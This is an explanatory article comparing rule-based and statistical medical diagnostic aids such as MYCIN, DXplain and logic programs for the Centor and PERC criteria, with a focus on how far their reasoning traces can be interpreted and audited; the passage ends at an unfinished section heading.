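# Rule-Based and Statistical Systems for Medical Diagnosis: Interpretability and Auditability

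## Two ways to build a diagnostic aid, and the case for rules

A diagnostic decision support system is software that takes findings about a patient (symptoms, signs on examination, laboratory results) and suggests to a clinician which diseases might explain them, or which question or test to try next. One long-lived example is DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in 1984. A doctor picks the patient's findings from a fixed vocabulary and gets back a ranked list of diagnoses, but still makes the decision. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*, the program also shows why each disease is worth considering, what further information would be useful, and which of the patient's findings would be unusual for that disease.

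Developers have built diagnostic aids in two ways. In a symbolic system, people write medical knowledge as explicit rules and facts, and a general inference procedure derives conclusions from them. In a statistical model, the conclusions depend on numbers estimated from data. Statistical models range from simple tables of disease frequencies to elaborate systems such as large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Advocates of symbolic systems argue that clinicians can read and check them in a way that is impossible with statistical models.

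Research on computer-aided diagnosis began in the 1960s with flow charts, Boolean algebra and decision analysis. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) judged in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that these methods had little practical value outside very narrow fields. Some groups, including de Dombal and coworkers in the 1970s, worked with probability, but Adams observed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that researchers often lacked the data to estimate the probabilities they needed. Others concluded that a program would have to imitate how experts think. In the early 1970s a team at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that used if-then rules to give advice on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them.

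Neither approach came into clinical use quickly. In 1987 Schwartz and his coauthors found that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. Statistical methods gained ground as medical data accumulated and machine learning improved, and the arrival of LLMs then led to new comparisons with the older systems. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with two LLMs in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*.

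### One sore throat, handled both ways

An adult comes to a general practitioner with a sore throat. The cause is probably a virus, but in a minority of cases it is group A streptococcus, a bacterium for which guidelines recommend antibiotics. *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care* (Aalbers, O'Brien and colleagues, 2011) pooled 21 studies covering 4,839 patients to see how well ordinary signs distinguish the two. The Centor score, the most widely recognised prediction rule, uses four findings: exudate (patches of pus) on the tonsils, tender lymph nodes at the front of the neck, a history of fever above 38°C, and no cough. Suppose this patient has all four.

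One strategy from an American guideline translates directly into if-then rules:

- IF an adult with a sore throat has all four findings, THEN prescribe an antibiotic.
- IF the adult has two or three of them, THEN run a rapid test for the streptococcus, and prescribe only if it is positive.
- IF the adult has one or none, THEN do not prescribe.

The patient matches the opening rule and gets an antibiotic. A colleague can see why from the four findings and that rule alone. The rules end in a treatment, as guidelines usually do, but they could instead end in a diagnosis, such as "conclude that streptococcal infection is likely," and the program would run the same way.

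Bayes' theorem handles the patient differently. It starts from the prior, the probability of the disease before anyone looks at the findings, and revises it with likelihoods, which measure how often a finding occurs in people with the disease and in people without it. The result is the posterior, the probability of the disease given the finding. For a disease D and a finding S:

P(D | S) = P(D) × P(S | D) ÷ [P(D) × P(S | D) + P(not D) × P(S | not D)]

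Exudate alone raises the probability that an adult with a sore throat has the streptococcus from 10% to just under 20%. The 10% prior is the top of the 5% to 10% range that Aalbers and colleagues give for adults. They found exudate in 57% of patients with the streptococcus and no exudate in 74% of those without it, so 26% of uninfected patients had exudate. Among 1,000 adults with sore throats, 100 would have the infection, and 57 of these would have exudate. Of the 900 without the infection, 234 would have exudate. That makes 291 people with exudate, of whom 57 are infected, so the odds are still about four to one against the streptococcus.

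With several findings, the arithmetic is easier in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency in people with the disease divided by its frequency in people without it. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. The pooled ratios are 2.20 for exudate, 1.65 for tender nodes, 1.65 for fever and 1.46 for the absence of cough. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by the product of these ratios, about 8.7, gives nearly even odds, or a probability of 49%.

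This multiplication is sound only if the findings are conditionally independent. That is, among patients with the disease, and separately among patients without it, having one finding must not make another more or less likely. Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, reports the nickname "Idiot Bayes" for this assumption combined with the assumption that the patient has exactly one disease. The sore throat shows what it can cost. When Aalbers and colleagues looked at patients who had all four findings together, the likelihood ratio was 3.85, not 8.7, and the posterior comes to 30%. Presumably fever, swollen nodes and exudate tend to occur together whatever the germ, so that multiplying their ratios counts some of the same evidence more than once. (The score's ratio also comes from fewer studies than the separate ones, which may explain part of the gap.)

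Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each finding becomes a numerical weight. With natural logarithms, the prior contributes −2.20, the exudate +0.79, the nodes and the fever +0.50 each, and the absent cough +0.38. The total is close to zero, which again means even odds. Szolovits points out that many early diagnostic programs added up scores in much this way, whether or not their builders thought of the scores as probabilities.

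The two methods also differ in how they handle local prevalence. With the measured likelihood ratio of 3.85, a patient with all four findings has a 17% chance of streptococcal infection in a practice where 5% of sore-throat patients have it, and a 40% chance where 15% do. The if-then rules lead to the same prescription in both practices unless they include the local prevalence.

### Where the knowledge comes from, and what form it takes

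The three rules combine expert judgment with data, since a guideline body chose the cut-offs but the underlying score came from data on a group of emergency-department patients. The labels "symbolic" and "statistical" combine two separate questions. The first is whether experts wrote the knowledge or a program learned it from data, and the second is whether the machine stores it as rules or numerical weights. Even careful surveys blur this distinction. *Interpretability of Clinical Decision Support Systems Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) divides systems into knowledge-based and data-based, and places Bayesian models under both headings.

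| Form of the knowledge | Written by experts | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | MYCIN | Bayesian Rule Lists |
| Numerical weights | Pathfinder, DXplain | Logistic regression, neural networks, LLMs |

Pathfinder, a program from Stanford and the University of Southern California for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, is the clearest example of expert knowledge in numerical form. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which nodes stand for diseases and findings, and directed links show which depend on which and carry probabilities. *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System* (2013) gives its size as 63 diseases and more than 100 findings. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) explains that the designer of such a network must obtain every variable, link and probability from an expert. Pathfinder's came from the pathologist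 Bharat Nathwani rather than from a database. David Heckerman, who built the program with Nathwani, recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that even under the assumption of independent findings, one person had to assess almost ten thousand probabilities.

A learning method can also select rules from patient records, without a specialist writing them. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) applies one such method, Bayesian Rule Lists, to stroke prediction. The method produces an ordered list of if-then statements.

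DXplain is harder to classify because its makers call it an expert system and maintain its contents by hand, yet it uses disease profiles instead of chains of rules like MYCIN's. The profiles average 53 findings each. For each pairing of a disease with a finding, the knowledge base (the program's store of medical knowledge) records how often the finding occurs in the disease and how strongly it suggests the disease, each as a number. Each finding also has a weight for how important it is to explain, and each disease has a rough grade of prevalence, from very common to very rare. The program combines these through what Massachusetts General Hospital calls "a modified form of Bayesian logic". DXplain therefore belongs beside Pathfinder in the table, because people wrote its knowledge and it reasons with weights. MYCIN is not a pure case either, because its rules carried certainty factors, numbers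 from −1 to 1 for how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts how MYCIN's builders first tried to treat such numbers as probabilities and then gave up a purely probabilistic reading.

The distinction between form and source matters because the case for rules relies on both. A doctor can follow a chain of if-then statements because of its form, and may trust the statements because a specialist vouched for them. A learned rule list is also readable, but no specialist vouched for its rules. Pathfinder has no rules to read, although all its numbers came from a specialist.

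### Interpretability and auditability

"Transparency" covers two similar ideas, interpretability and auditability. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system gets from its inputs to its output. Xu and colleagues connect it with a transparent model structure and a clear relationship between input and output. Auditability is the degree to which someone else can check and reproduce a system's outputs and identify their causes, before or after use.

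Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity for independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They argue that explanations of how a system works help an auditor, but that a system can be auditable without them if there is documentation, traceable data and access to logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar definition for AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on their own. Under that definition, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after its run.

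A diagnostic program can be fully interpretable and still be very hard to audit. Suppose a clinic puts the three sore-throat rules into a program on its tablets. Any nurse can follow how the program reaches its result, but the clinic keeps no record of the findings that staff enter, and the manager sometimes changes the cut-offs without noting the date. A patient sent home without antibiotics returns some weeks later with rheumatic fever, a complication of streptococcal infection. Nobody can establish whether a nurse missed a tender node, whether the cut-off was different that day, or whether the program worked as intended and the patient was unlucky.

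Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to score photographs of the throat, and no one there can explain how its weights turn an image into a score. The hospital stores every image and score along with the software version, and it has confirmed that the same image always produces the same score. When false alarms rise sharply in March, an auditor runs February's images through March's software, gets the same scores as in February, and eventually traces the problem to a new camera. She has checked and reproduced the outputs and found the cause without understanding how the network works. If the fault had been in the weights, she could have traced it to a software version but not to a step of reasoning.

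Complaints about LLMs often mix interpretability and auditability. Feldman and colleagues object that an LLM can give different responses to the same input, which is a problem of auditability, and that it typically provides no reasoning for its output, which is a problem of interpretability. A hospital might fix the first problem without fixing the second.

### The argument in six premises

Gemou and Lamprou (2025) give a recent version of the case for rules in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*. Their program uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which the program is a set of logical rules and a solver finds every consistent set of conclusions they support. The argument for rules has six premises, assembled here from several advocates because few set out every step in one place.

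1. The system's explanation is the reasoning it actually used. A symbolic system reaches a conclusion by applying rules to facts, and it can keep a trace, a record of which rules and facts produced that conclusion. Showing the trace to the user therefore gives a faithful explanation, one that reports the computation behind the output. Gemou and Lamprou ground the advantage of symbolic systems in these explicit links between facts and conclusions. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) makes the same point about Prolog, a logic programming language, describing its reasoning engine as faithful and its traces as precise and auditable.

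2. A clinician who reads the explanation can judge whether it is medically sound. A faithful record is of little use to a doctor who cannot tell a good step from a bad one. Here advocates can point to how MYCIN began. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recalls that the team first considered storing its knowledge as a semantic network, a web of linked facts, and had trouble fitting infectious disease into it. They turned to rules, which the project's medical experts, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, found easier to understand, particularly because chained rules formed lines of reasoning that the two could criticise.

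3. Statistical models cannot offer the same. Feldman and colleagues, writing about LLMs from early 2024, describe them as predominantly black boxes, systems that an observer knows only by their inputs and outputs. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025), a test of LLMs on a checklist for reports of clinical trials, contrasts Prolog's traceable reasoning with the models' lack of the auditability that clinical decisions require. Some statistical models do come with explanations. The advocate's reply is that these are post-hoc explanations: a separate method produces them after the fact, and they may not match what the model did.

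4. People can check rules before and after use. MYCIN's builders kept the medical rules apart from the procedure that applied them, so they could examine and edit a rule as a piece of data. A working prototype let Cohen and Axline see the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. After a wrong diagnosis, the trace should lead back to the rule or fact responsible, and Gemou and Lamprou name the discovery of flaws in the knowledge base as one of its uses. This premise concerns auditability, where the preceding ones concern interpretability.

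5. These gains are worth their cost in coverage and upkeep. The cost is common ground. Gemou and Lamprou attribute the limited adoption of symbolic systems to the labour of building and maintaining large knowledge bases, and they use an LLM to write the rules in the hope of reducing it. Schwartz and his coauthors thought internal medicine so broad and complex that capturing it in rules was difficult, if not impossible. They added that new rules often interfered with old ones in unexpected ways. The premise is a comparison: being able to read and check a system is worth more than the diseases it leaves out and the hours that experts spend on it.

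6. Clinicians therefore rely on such systems more appropriately. Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Schwartz and his coauthors called it unreasonable for a physician to rely on a program that gives no explanation, since any consultant must justify its conclusions to the doctor responsible for the patient. Feldman and colleagues hold that physicians are more likely to accept suggestions from a system that can explain its reasoning. Acceptance is only half of what the premise covers, because doctors must also turn down explained advice when it is wrong.

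## How a logic-based system reaches a diagnosis and shows its steps

The case for rule-based systems starts from the premise that a symbolic system's explanation is the reasoning it actually used. MYCIN is a good test of this premise because its builders described in detail how the program reasoned, what it recorded and how it turned that record into answers for a doctor. Later logic programs are based on a more exact theory and can print fuller explanations, but the basic method is similar.

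### From a goal to a question

A MYCIN rule has a premise, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, and an action, usually a conclusion with a certainty factor. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes 200 such rules in the 1975 program, and the number had grown to almost 500 by 1978. For each item of information, such as the identity of an organism, the program keeps a list of the rules that can conclude something about it. A new rule goes on the right list as soon as someone adds it. The program links rules into chains for each patient rather than in advance.

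MYCIN builds its chains of rules backwards, from a conclusion to the facts that would support it, a method called backward chaining. Every consultation starts with one goal rule, whose first condition is that the patient has an organism that needs treatment. MYCIN looks up the rules that could determine whether this is true. One of them covers organisms that cause significant disease, so MYCIN sets a subgoal of finding out whether the organism is significant. A rule about significance depends on whether the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can infer where a sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

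MYCIN applies its rules through two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, which call each other. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions in order, rejects the rule if one fails, and records the conclusion if they all hold. When it lacks a value, it calls FINDOUT. For laboratory data, FINDOUT asks the doctor first and uses rules only if the doctor does not know. For matters of judgment, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries the rules first. FINDOUT tries every rule that bears on a value instead of stopping at the first success. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that few of the rules gave certain conclusions, so the program had to collect all the evidence for and against each hypothesis. The chapter adds that working backwards was practical because the program could ask relevant questions that doctors could answer in a word, without learning an input language.

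### The history tree and the WHY and HOW commands

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes part of a consultation about a bacterium labelled ORGANISM-1. The system's fifteenth question is whether the infection is hospital-acquired, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering.

MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 037, with the conditions already met separated from the one still open. The organism is known to be Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It is not yet known whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the patient did not, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is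 *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

If the user types WHY again, the program moves up one level in its reasoning and explains that it needs the category for Rule 003, which helps identify the organism. The program has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also matches a known member of its category in its need for oxygen and its growth pattern, Rule 003 gives strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

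MYCIN's HOW command traces a conclusion back to the rules and answers that support it. When the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism is facultative, the program cites Rule 027, which assigned a certainty of 0.8 to facultative and 0.2 to anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the doctor asks about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

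Both commands read a record called the history tree, which the program builds as it reasons. Each node is a goal, stored with the question or rules that the program used to pursue it. After the doctor has answered, the relevant part looks like this:

```
GOAL  identity of ORGANISM-1
      question 7; Rule 009 failed; Rule 003 succeeded
   |
   +-- GOAL  Gram stain
   |         question 11
   |
   +-- GOAL  category
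             Rule 037 succeeded
          |
          +-- GOAL  hospital-acquired?
                    question 15
```

The WHY command moves from a goal to its parent and prints the rule that connects them. The HOW command starts at a goal and lists the rules or the answer that settled it. Programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so one translation routine can turn any rule into a readable sentence. The explanation therefore comes from the rule itself, and nobody has to write a separate one that might stop matching the rule.

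The record also shows why MYCIN did not reach a conclusion or use a rule. When a doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus, the program finds every rule that could have concluded streptococcus and reports what happened to each. In the example that Scott and colleagues print, the only such rule is Rule 033, which requires a spherical organism. MYCIN had already recorded the organism as a rod, so it never tried the rule. In another exchange, MYCIN reports that it skipped Rule 112 because using it would have been circular. The rule required the organism's identity, which the program was still trying to find.

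A trace is less useful to a reader who cannot see the rules behind it, and those rules change over time. Shortliffe prints an earlier version of Rule 037 with no condition about hospitals, so anyone checking an old consultation would need the rule set from that date.

### Facts, rules and stable models

Logic programming gives this kind of reasoning a general language and a precise account of what follows from a set of rules. A program consists of facts and rules, and a user runs it by posing a query. The sore-throat findings from the Centor score can serve as an example:

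```
strep_likely(P) :- pus_on_tonsils(P), tender_nodes(P),
                   fever(P), not cough(P).

pus_on_tonsils(ben).   tender_nodes(ben).   fever(ben).

?- strep_likely(ben).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the capital P is a variable that can stand for any patient. Prolog answers the query by backward chaining. It finds a rule whose left-hand side matches the query, replaces P with `ben`, and works through the four conditions as new goals from left to right. If a goal fails, Prolog goes back to the last point where it had another option and tries that.

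The condition `not cough(ben)` succeeds because Prolog searches for a proof that Ben has a cough and finds none. Under this convention, called negation as failure, the program treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. The convention suits a train timetable, where an unlisted train does not run. How well it suits a medical record depends on how complete the record is.

Prolog's search has a weakness with circular rules. Suppose a program contains only these two:

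```
viral     :- not bacterial.
bacterial :- not viral.
```

To prove `viral`, Prolog must fail to prove `bacterial`, for which it must try to prove `viral`, and so on without end. Answer set programming (ASP), which underlies Gemou and Lamprou's program McCoy, avoids this by defining the answer independently of any search. It looks for stable models, which are sets of conclusions that the rules exactly reproduce. The test for a candidate set has three steps:

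1. Delete every rule that contains `not x` for some x in the set.
2. Remove the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules.
3. Derive everything that follows from what is left. The set is a stable model if the result is the same set.

For the candidate {viral}, step 1 deletes the second rule because it depends on `not viral`. Step 2 turns the first rule into the plain fact `viral`. Step 3 yields {viral} again, so the set is stable. {bacterial} is stable by the same reasoning. The empty set fails because the test yields both conclusions, and the set containing both fails because the test yields neither. The program therefore has two stable models, one for each explanation of the sore throat.

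An integrity constraint is a rule with nothing on the left, and it removes models that break a condition. For example, `:- viral, rapid_test_positive.` forbids any model that contains both. If a clinic adopted this constraint and recorded a positive rapid test, only the bacterial model would remain. Neither the order of the rules nor the order of the conditions within them affects the result in ASP (Nieves, Lindgren and Cortés, 2013, *Agent-Based Reasoning in Medical Planning and Diagnosis Combining Multiple Strategies*).

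### Two ways to produce a justification

The results of most ASP solvers are hard to explain because the solvers replace variables with every possible value, then search for complete models with techniques that do not resemble human reasoning. Two tools, s(CASP) and xclingo, produce explanations in different ways.

The s(CASP) system starts from a query and works backwards, as MYCIN and Prolog do. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) defines its justification tree as the list of statements along the path of the successful proof, together with the proof that the integrity constraints hold. The answer is a partial stable model, which contains only what the query needs.

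The system also has to prove negative statements, so its compiler adds ordinary rules for `not`, called duals. If a conclusion has two rules, it fails only when both rules fail, and each rule fails when at least one of its conditions does. The duals allow the justification to show why something is absent. In one example from Arias and colleagues, a program recommends an artificial lens to Peter, a short-sighted student. The justification shows that the program rejected glasses because he likes sports, contact lenses because he is afraid to touch his eyes, and laser surgery because he is short of money. The program concludes that he is short of money because he is a student and it has no evidence that he has rich parents.

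The other tool, xclingo, adds explanations to a conventional solver, clingo. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020) describe it in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* and demonstrate it on a diagnosis problem. Programmers attach text to rules in comment lines, which an ordinary solver ignores. xclingo translates these notes into extra rules, runs clingo, and uses the results to build trees that show which rules derived each conclusion. According to *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), xclingo can explain only statements that belong to the model, so it cannot explain why a statement is absent. Alviano (2023), in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*, describes a third system, xASP, which can explain absences because its graphs show why a statement is true or false in a given model.

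### A worked example: ruling out pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It can kill, but its symptoms are common, and testing everyone also does harm, partly through radiation from scans. The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria, or PERC, help emergency doctors decide when they can safely skip testing. The doctor must first judge the probability of embolism to be below 15%, then answer "no" to eight questions. *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008) lists the questions, which cover age over 49, a pulse above 99, blood oxygen below 95%, coughing up blood, use of estrogen, an earlier clot, recent surgery or serious injury, and swelling in one leg.

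As a logic program the rule takes nine lines:

```
ruled_out(P)     :- low_suspicion(P), not perc_positive(P).

perc_positive(P) :- older_than_49(P).
perc_positive(P) :- pulse_above_99(P).
perc_positive(P) :- oxygen_below_95(P).
perc_positive(P) :- coughing_blood(P).
perc_positive(P) :- taking_estrogen(P).
perc_positive(P) :- earlier_clot(P).
perc_positive(P) :- recent_surgery_or_injury(P).
perc_positive(P) :- one_leg_swollen(P).
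```

Ana is 34 and has chest pain when she breathes in. Her doctor thinks embolism unlikely, and a nurse asks all eight questions and gets eight noes. The minus sign below is explicit negation (also called classical negation), which records that a statement is false:

```
low_suspicion(ana).
-older_than_49(ana).              -pulse_above_99(ana).
-oxygen_below_95(ana).            -coughing_blood(ana).
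-taking_estrogen(ana).            -earlier_clot(ana).
-recent_surgery_or_injury(ana).   -one_leg_swollen(ana).
```

The query `?- ruled_out(ana).` succeeds. Set out by hand in the format of s(CASP), without the auxiliary steps, the trace is:

```
embolism is ruled out for ana, because
    suspicion is low for ana, and
    there is no evidence that ana meets a PERC criterion, because
        there is no evidence that ana is older than 49, and
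        there is no evidence that ana has a pulse above 99, and
        there is no evidence that ana has oxygen below 95, and
        there is no evidence that ana is coughing blood, and
        there is no evidence that ana is taking estrogen, and
        there is no evidence that ana has had a clot, and
        there is no evidence that ana had recent surgery or injury, and
        there is no evidence that ana has one swollen leg.
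```

A doctor can check this line by line against the published rule. If Ana had met one of the criteria, the query would have failed. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* explains that a single positive criterion means only that PERC cannot rule out an embolism.

The program's rule came from statistics, although it looks like pure expert knowledge. *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) describes how researchers collected 21 variables on 3,148 emergency patients and chose which to keep using logistic regression, which gives each variable a numerical weight. The final rule uses eight of the variables without their weights, so a single "yes" is enough to stop the program from ruling out an embolism. The aim was to identify patients whose probability of embolism was below about 2%, the point at which a patient has more to lose than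 to gain from testing.

Kline and colleagues then tested the rule on 8,138 patients in 13 emergency departments. Among patients whom doctors rated as low risk, 3.0% had a clot within 45 days. Of the 1,666 low-risk patients who also had a "no" for every question, 15 had a clot and one more died, a combined rate of 1.0%. The doctor's initial judgment matters a great deal, because the clot rate was 31.1% among patients whose risk doctors rated above 40%. *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* still reserves PERC for patients with a very low initial probability. The program records that judgment as a single fact, `low_suspicion(ana)`, so the trace doesn't show the doctor's reasons for it.

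### When a blank counts as a "no"

Suppose the nurse is interrupted and never asks about estrogen, so the record lacks the line `-taking_estrogen(ana)`. The program still rules out embolism and produces the same trace, because with or without that line it finds no evidence that Ana takes estrogen. If she takes a contraceptive pill containing estrogen, the program's result is wrong.

The mistake would not be rare, since 870 of the 8,138 patients (11%) in the study by Kline and colleagues were taking estrogen. Their electronic form also did not accept entries with missing data, so the 1.0% figure comes from patients with all eight answers recorded. A program that fills in missing answers with "no" applies a different rule from the one they tested.

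Explicit negation repairs the program. The new version demands a recorded "no" for every criterion:

```
ruled_out(P) :- low_suspicion(P),
    -older_than_49(P),            -pulse_above_99(P),
    -oxygen_below_95(P),          -coughing_blood(P),
    -taking_estrogen(P),          -earlier_clot(P),
    -recent_surgery_or_injury(P), -one_leg_swollen(P).

ask(P, estrogen) :- low_suspicion(P),
    not taking_estrogen(P), not -taking_estrogen(P).
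```

With the estrogen answer missing, `ruled_out(ana)` now fails. The `ask` rule detects the gap by combining the two kinds of negation. It applies when the program can derive neither that Ana takes estrogen nor that she does not. A full program would have one such rule for each criterion. Once the nurse records a "no", the query succeeds again, and "there is no evidence that ana is taking estrogen" in the trace becomes "it is not the case that ana is taking estrogen". If two nurses record contradictory answers, an automatic constraint leaves the program with no stable model, and it draws no conclusion.

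Shortliffe lists two MYCIN tests that distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. NOTSAME succeeds when the program lacks good evidence for a value, and THOUGHTNOT succeeds only when it has evidence against the value. If the doctor answers UNKNOWN and MYCIN cannot settle a rule's condition, it draws no conclusion from that rule. Defaults have to be written as rules, so the program can explain them like any other conclusion.

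Requiring explicit negation everywhere would not work either. Nieves and colleagues discuss a guideline that allows a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease only after the doctor has excluded every other condition that could cause the patient's symptoms. Nobody can exclude them all with certainty, so a program that required proof of each exclusion would never diagnose Alzheimer's disease, although it causes about 70% of dementia cases. For each finding, someone has to make a medical decision about whether its absence from the record is enough to rule it out, and the program expresses that decision as the choice between `not` and a minus sign.

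### Reasoning from diseases to findings

So far the rules have run from findings to conclusions. Abduction runs the other way and looks for diseases that would account for the findings. It needs rules of a different kind, as Nieves and colleagues note, because the knowledge base must state what each disease causes:

```
breathless :- embolism.
breathless :- pneumonia.
fever      :- pneumonia.
```

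The programmer also lists the hypotheses that the program may assume, here `embolism` and `pneumonia`. An explanation is a set of these hypotheses that, added to the program, produces the observed findings. In ASP, a pair of circular rules for each disease, like the two for `viral` and `bacterial`, lets the disease be either present or absent, which gives four combinations. The constraint `:- not breathless.` removes any model that does not produce breathlessness, leaving embolism alone, pneumonia alone, or both. If the patient also has a fever, the constraint `:- not fever.` removes the model with embolism alone.

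Two explanations are left, pneumonia alone and pneumonia with embolism. Many programs choose the explanation with fewer diseases, but patients can have two diseases at once, and in this case the second could be fatal. The toy rules are also too rigid, since embolism itself sometimes causes fever. Nieves and colleagues handle uncertainty by labeling their rules with terms such as "probable" or "possible". Their design for diagnosing dementia also combines both directions of reasoning. One component infers a suspected disease from the observations, and another checks whether that disease would explain them.

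### A full-scale system for heart failure

PERC is small enough to print in full, but *A Physician Advisory System for Chronic Heart Failure Management* (Chen, Marple and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that encodes an entire American guideline of nearly 80 pages. The doctor supplies the diagnosis and the stage of the disease, and the system advises on treatment. It takes in 5 demographic details, 8 measurements and 25 related diseases and symptoms, and can recommend 11 kinds of drug, 9 management goals and 4 devices or operations. The guideline contains just over 60 rules, and the first version of the system took about two months to write.

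The programmers worked from seven recurring patterns, and the first two correspond to the two versions of the PERC program. Under "aggressive reasoning" a treatment goes ahead unless there is evidence of danger, while "conservative reasoning" requires evidence of safety first. The programmers seem to have chosen between the two based on the guideline's wording. They read "unless contraindicated" as aggressive and a recommendation for patients "in the absence of" an earlier heart attack as conservative.

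Their sample patient is a 78-year-old woman with a weakened heart. The system recommends ACE inhibitors, a standard class of heart drug, because it finds no record of pregnancy or of angioedema, a dangerous swelling that makes these drugs unsafe. Chen and colleagues point out that under the conservative pattern, the system would have withheld the drug until someone recorded both as absent. Her age rules out pregnancy, but she could still have angioedema that no one recorded.

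Other patterns deal with treatments that depend on each other. A patient who retains fluid should not have beta blockers without diuretics, so if something rules out the diuretics, the system withdraws the beta blockers as well. For drugs that doctors should not combine, the programmers wrote rules that block a drug once the system has recommended the others. Chen (2016), in *Automating Disease Management Using Answer Set Programming*, explains that a plain integrity constraint fails here because, if the patient qualifies for every one of the drugs, it eliminates all the models and leaves no advice. The system can also reason by abduction. Given little information about a patient, it infers that a particular drug combination would be justified only if the patient had already had the standard treatment.

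The original system printed its reasons as a bare list of statements, which Chen and colleagues admitted was hard to decipher. Arias and colleagues later ran the guideline through s(CASP), which produced an indented explanation in English. For ACE inhibitors, the explanation includes the statement that there is no evidence of a history of angioedema, which a doctor can check. The explanation that xclingo produced for the same recommendation left out every contraindication for which there was no evidence. xclingo was also much slower, taking 1 minute 53 seconds compared with 0.35 seconds for s(CASP), because the program has 1,024 complete models and xclingo had to process each one. Producing the justification added at most 15% to s(CASP)'s running time.

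The guideline warns against routinely using an ACE inhibitor, a related drug called an ARB, and an aldosterone antagonist together. The system's printed explanation shows a stricter rule, under which the system treats each of the other two drugs as incompatible with the ACE inhibitor and discards both. The programmers may have changed the rule on purpose, or they may have misread the guideline. A cardiologist could spot the difference by reading the trace, which is a point in favour of such systems, but nothing in the trace indicates a problem. The published testing would not necessarily have caught it either, because Chen and colleagues tested the system in-house against their own interpretation of the guideline. They had planned a clinical trial but not yet done it.

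### What makes a trace faithful

MYCIN's history tree is a faithful record of the computation because the program writes it while applying its rules, and the explanation prints those same rules. The link is more direct in s(CASP), where the justification tree is the successful proof. Changing a rule that the proof used changes both the conclusion and its explanation on the next run.

xclingo builds its derivation tree after the solver has found a model, so the tree does not show the order in which the solver worked. In that sense it is a post-hoc explanation. Unlike most post-hoc explanations of statistical models, it uses the program's own rules, and anyone can verify that those rules lead from the facts to the conclusion. In ASP the rules define which conclusions are correct, whatever route the solver takes, so a valid derivation is a genuine reason for the conclusion.

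The explanation shown to the user can still misrepresent the proof, because programmers using s(CASP) can hide steps and replace the standard wording with their own. In one example from Arias and colleagues, the default wording is that there is no evidence that Bob is at home, while the customised wording is "Bob does not stay at home". With the same edit, the original PERC program would print "Ana does not take estrogen" when nobody had asked her. The program would not have established that claim, even though the proof would be unchanged.

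A trace also covers only the reasoning done by rules. MYCIN's early method for choosing drugs was ordinary program code, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* acknowledges that the program could not justify those choices the way it justified its diagnoses. Even the explanations of diagnoses relied on some hand-written code, because Scott and colleagues built their knowledge of how MYCIN tries and rejects rules into the routines that answer questions. If someone had changed the reasoning procedure without updating those routines, the explanations would have described a process that the program no longer followed.

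Within these limits, the first premise is correct. When a program derives a conclusion from rules, the trace gives the reasoning the program used, even if the conclusion is wrong. When the nurse forgot to ask about estrogen, the program ruled out embolism because it had found no evidence of any criterion, and the trace gave that reason. To catch the error, a doctor would have to notice the words "no evidence" and ask whether anyone had looked. The trace omits the reasons why the age limit is 49 and why estrogen matters, because the program never used them.

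## What the displayed steps leave unexplained

The second premise of the case for rules is that a clinician who reads a trace can judge whether it is medically sound. Much of the evidence against it comes from MYCIN's builders. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, spent years trying to teach medical students from the program's rules. He found that the rules left out much of what a reader needs to judge them, including why each rule is true and why the program asks its questions in a particular order. Other researchers raised a separate problem with the numbers attached to the rules.

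### Why a rule is true

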